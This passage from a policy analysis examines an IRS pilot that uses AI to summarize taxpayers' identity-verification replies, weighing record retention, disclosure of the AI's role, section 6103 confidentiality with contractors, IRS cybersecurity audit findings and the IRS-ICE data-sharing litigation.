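The gap may be smaller in practice. The IRS could treat the log as part of the taxpayer's case record and keep it longer, and it would have to preserve relevant records once it expected a lawsuit. The audit trails its AI policy requires should also help, although the records may not exist despite the requirement. TIGTA found that audit data from a cloud-based IRS system never reached the agency's central repository, MeriTalk reported. The staff in charge of the repository hadn't known the system existed.

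If the software logs everything it gives the model, the log may contain the text of the nurse's letter for months after an employee has put the original in the classified waste. That text would be an unreliable substitute for the letter if the software had misread the scan.

Every extra copy of a driver's license could be stolen, which is a good reason not to keep everything forever. A sensible compromise would be to keep the scans, the summary, the version number and a list of the pages the tool opened until the taxpayer's time to sue has run out, and then delete them. All but the scans take up hardly any space. The taxpayer would also need a way to see these records. Section 6103 generally lets people obtain the IRS's information about their own returns, but the agency may refuse if release would seriously impair tax administration, and it might well make that argument in fraud cases.

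### Whether the IRS must disclose its use of AI

The IRS's AI policy doesn't explicitly require anyone to tell a taxpayer that software summarized her reply. Employees have to disclose generative AI's role in what they write only "as appropriate". An office could plausibly satisfy that by labeling the summary for the employee who reads it, since the summary never leaves the agency.

The right to be informed may not require the IRS to tell the taxpayer how it read her letter. In the IRS's description, which Halpern quotes, the right covers decisions about a taxpayer's account and "clear explanations of the outcomes". Telling her that the agency couldn't verify her identity may meet that standard. If the tool counts as high-impact AI, the IRS has to offer affected people a remedy or an appeal, but someone who doesn't know that the tool exists is unlikely to complain about it.

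A list of what the IRS received would be much more useful to the taxpayer than a standard sentence such as "we may use AI to process your reply", which would be honest but wouldn't help anyone spot a mistake. If the woman in Thornhill's example got a letter listing a lease and a utility bill, she would see at once that her employer's letter was missing. The tool would already have labeled the pages, so making the list should take little work, and a thief would learn only what he had sent. However, the list would have to come from the same file that the employee used, or it could look complete when the summary wasn't.

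### Section 6103, contractors and outside AI services

Section 6103 makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless the code specifically allows disclosure. Return information includes nearly everything the IRS receives or prepares in connection with a return. The nurse's note is therefore confidential, and an AI tool's summary of it almost certainly is too.

If an outside company hosts the language model, sending the model her letter discloses it to that company. The section allows disclosures to contractors who need the information for tax administration, subject to safeguards. This exception could cover a company that uses the letter to produce a summary for the IRS, but probably not one that keeps it to train its own commercial products, because such training isn't tax administration.

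The IRS warns its employees that public AI services typically retain, reuse or resell what people type into them. It bans unauthorized systems, so employees may not paste the nurse's letter into an ordinary chatbot account, but they may use an approved service from the same company. The letter's confidentiality then depends heavily on the terms of the contract, including how long the company stores prompts and which of its staff can read them, and no contract for the pilot is public.

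Charles Littlejohn, who worked for an IRS contractor, stole the tax information of thousands of people and gave it to news organizations. The Taxpayer Advocate Service cites his case in asking Congress for tougher penalties on contractors whose employees misuse returns. It is concerned about scanning, because the IRS planned to start sending many of the roughly 10 million paper individual returns it receives each year to contractors' own facilities in 2026.

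Clifford's tool also depends on scanning, since it can't read a paper letter until someone digitizes it. Cohn (2026) reports in *Problems found with security of IRS's Zero Paper Initiative* that the IRS's effort to reduce paper may be exposing taxpayers' data to security weaknesses. Securing the language model wouldn't help much if the scans were easy to steal before they reached it.

### A billion attempts a month

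Clifford explains the roughly 1 billion attempts a month to get at taxpayers' information mainly by saying that "your tax returns are gold" to fraudsters. A billion a month is nearly 400 attempts a second, so most must be automated. Bracken doesn't report what counts as an attempt. If every automated guess at a password counts, the figure is a poor guide to how many criminals are involved or how dangerous each attempt is.

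He called the agency "pretty damn good at protecting" the information and said there were "very few times" when it gets out. At this volume, even if the IRS blocked all but one attempt in a million, 1,000 a month would succeed.

FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* (2026) reports that TIGTA's latest review rated the IRS's security program "not effective" for fiscal year 2026. The program passed in three of the six areas that auditors assess: governing security, responding to incidents and recovering from them. It fell short in identifying risks, protecting systems and detecting problems. In six of the seven systems TIGTA sampled, the IRS hadn't fixed critical weaknesses within the required 30 days. The agency also didn't provide an inventory of its critical software.

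TIGTA found improvements since the year before, but *The IRS’s Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) still rated the program not effective overall. The IRS disputed the assessment of its continuous monitoring.

Clifford and TIGTA could both be right. The auditors judged how mature the agency's security practices are, not how many thefts had occurred, and an organization with weak practices can go years without a disaster. But detection is one of the areas where the IRS fell short, and TIGTA warned specifically about "undetected" misuse of taxpayers' data, so "very few times" can only refer to the cases the agency knows about.

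The pilot would give the IRS more taxpayer information to protect. Leases, licenses and employers' letters contain details that a tax return doesn't, and a thief could search summaries much faster than paper documents.

### The argument over sharing data

Clifford told the summit that laws and regulations stop agencies from sharing data, and that "there are really good things we could do" without those limits. He wants agencies to share more data with each other and with state and local governments. He believes AI and APIs now make this safe.

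He has a point about honest filers. The IRS already clears many flagged returns from its own records, without asking the filers for proof. If it could also check addresses with state motor vehicle departments, it might clear many more. The nurse might then not have needed to mail eleven pages, which would be a bigger improvement than summarizing them better.

The case against him comes mainly from the IRS's agreement to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In June 2025, ICE asked for more than 1.2 million records. The IRS used an automated process to match them with its own, then gave ICE the last known addresses of about 47,000 people, FedScoop reported. A federal judge found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times, which would make about nine in ten of the disclosures illegal.

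On 8 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld a November 2025 order blocking the IRS and ICE from sharing taxpayer data (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The judges found that the arrangement likely violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The government had relied on an exception in the tax code for criminal investigations. At an October hearing in another case, appeals judges in Boston suggested that the government's reading of that exception could let the administration seek nearly anyone's tax returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

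The agreement also had practical weaknesses. Associated Press' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* covers a TIGTA review of how the IRS carried out the deal. The review left the deal's legality to the courts. Technology that moves data quickly can repeat a mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone notices, so Clifford's confidence in APIs addresses only part of the concern.

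Clifford could fairly reply that ICE wanted the IRS's data to find people, whereas he wants to serve and protect taxpayers, and that he is asking for the law to change instead of stretching an exception. But once agencies have built a connection, a later administration can use it for other purposes. People could challenge the ICE agreement because section 6103 was strict, and loosening it, even for good purposes, could weaken the next challenge.

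Fear that the IRS will share taxpayers' data could also make fraud harder to detect. An immigrant who files an honest return might not want to send the IRS a lease with her current address if she thinks ICE could get it. If she doesn't answer, an IRS employee can't tell her silence from a thief's, and the IRS may treat her return as identity theft.

A narrower version of Clifford's idea would avoid some of this. The IRS could ask a state only whether a name and address match, get a yes or no, and keep no copy of the state's record. The state would still learn that someone had filed a return under that name, so Congress might still have to authorize the check.
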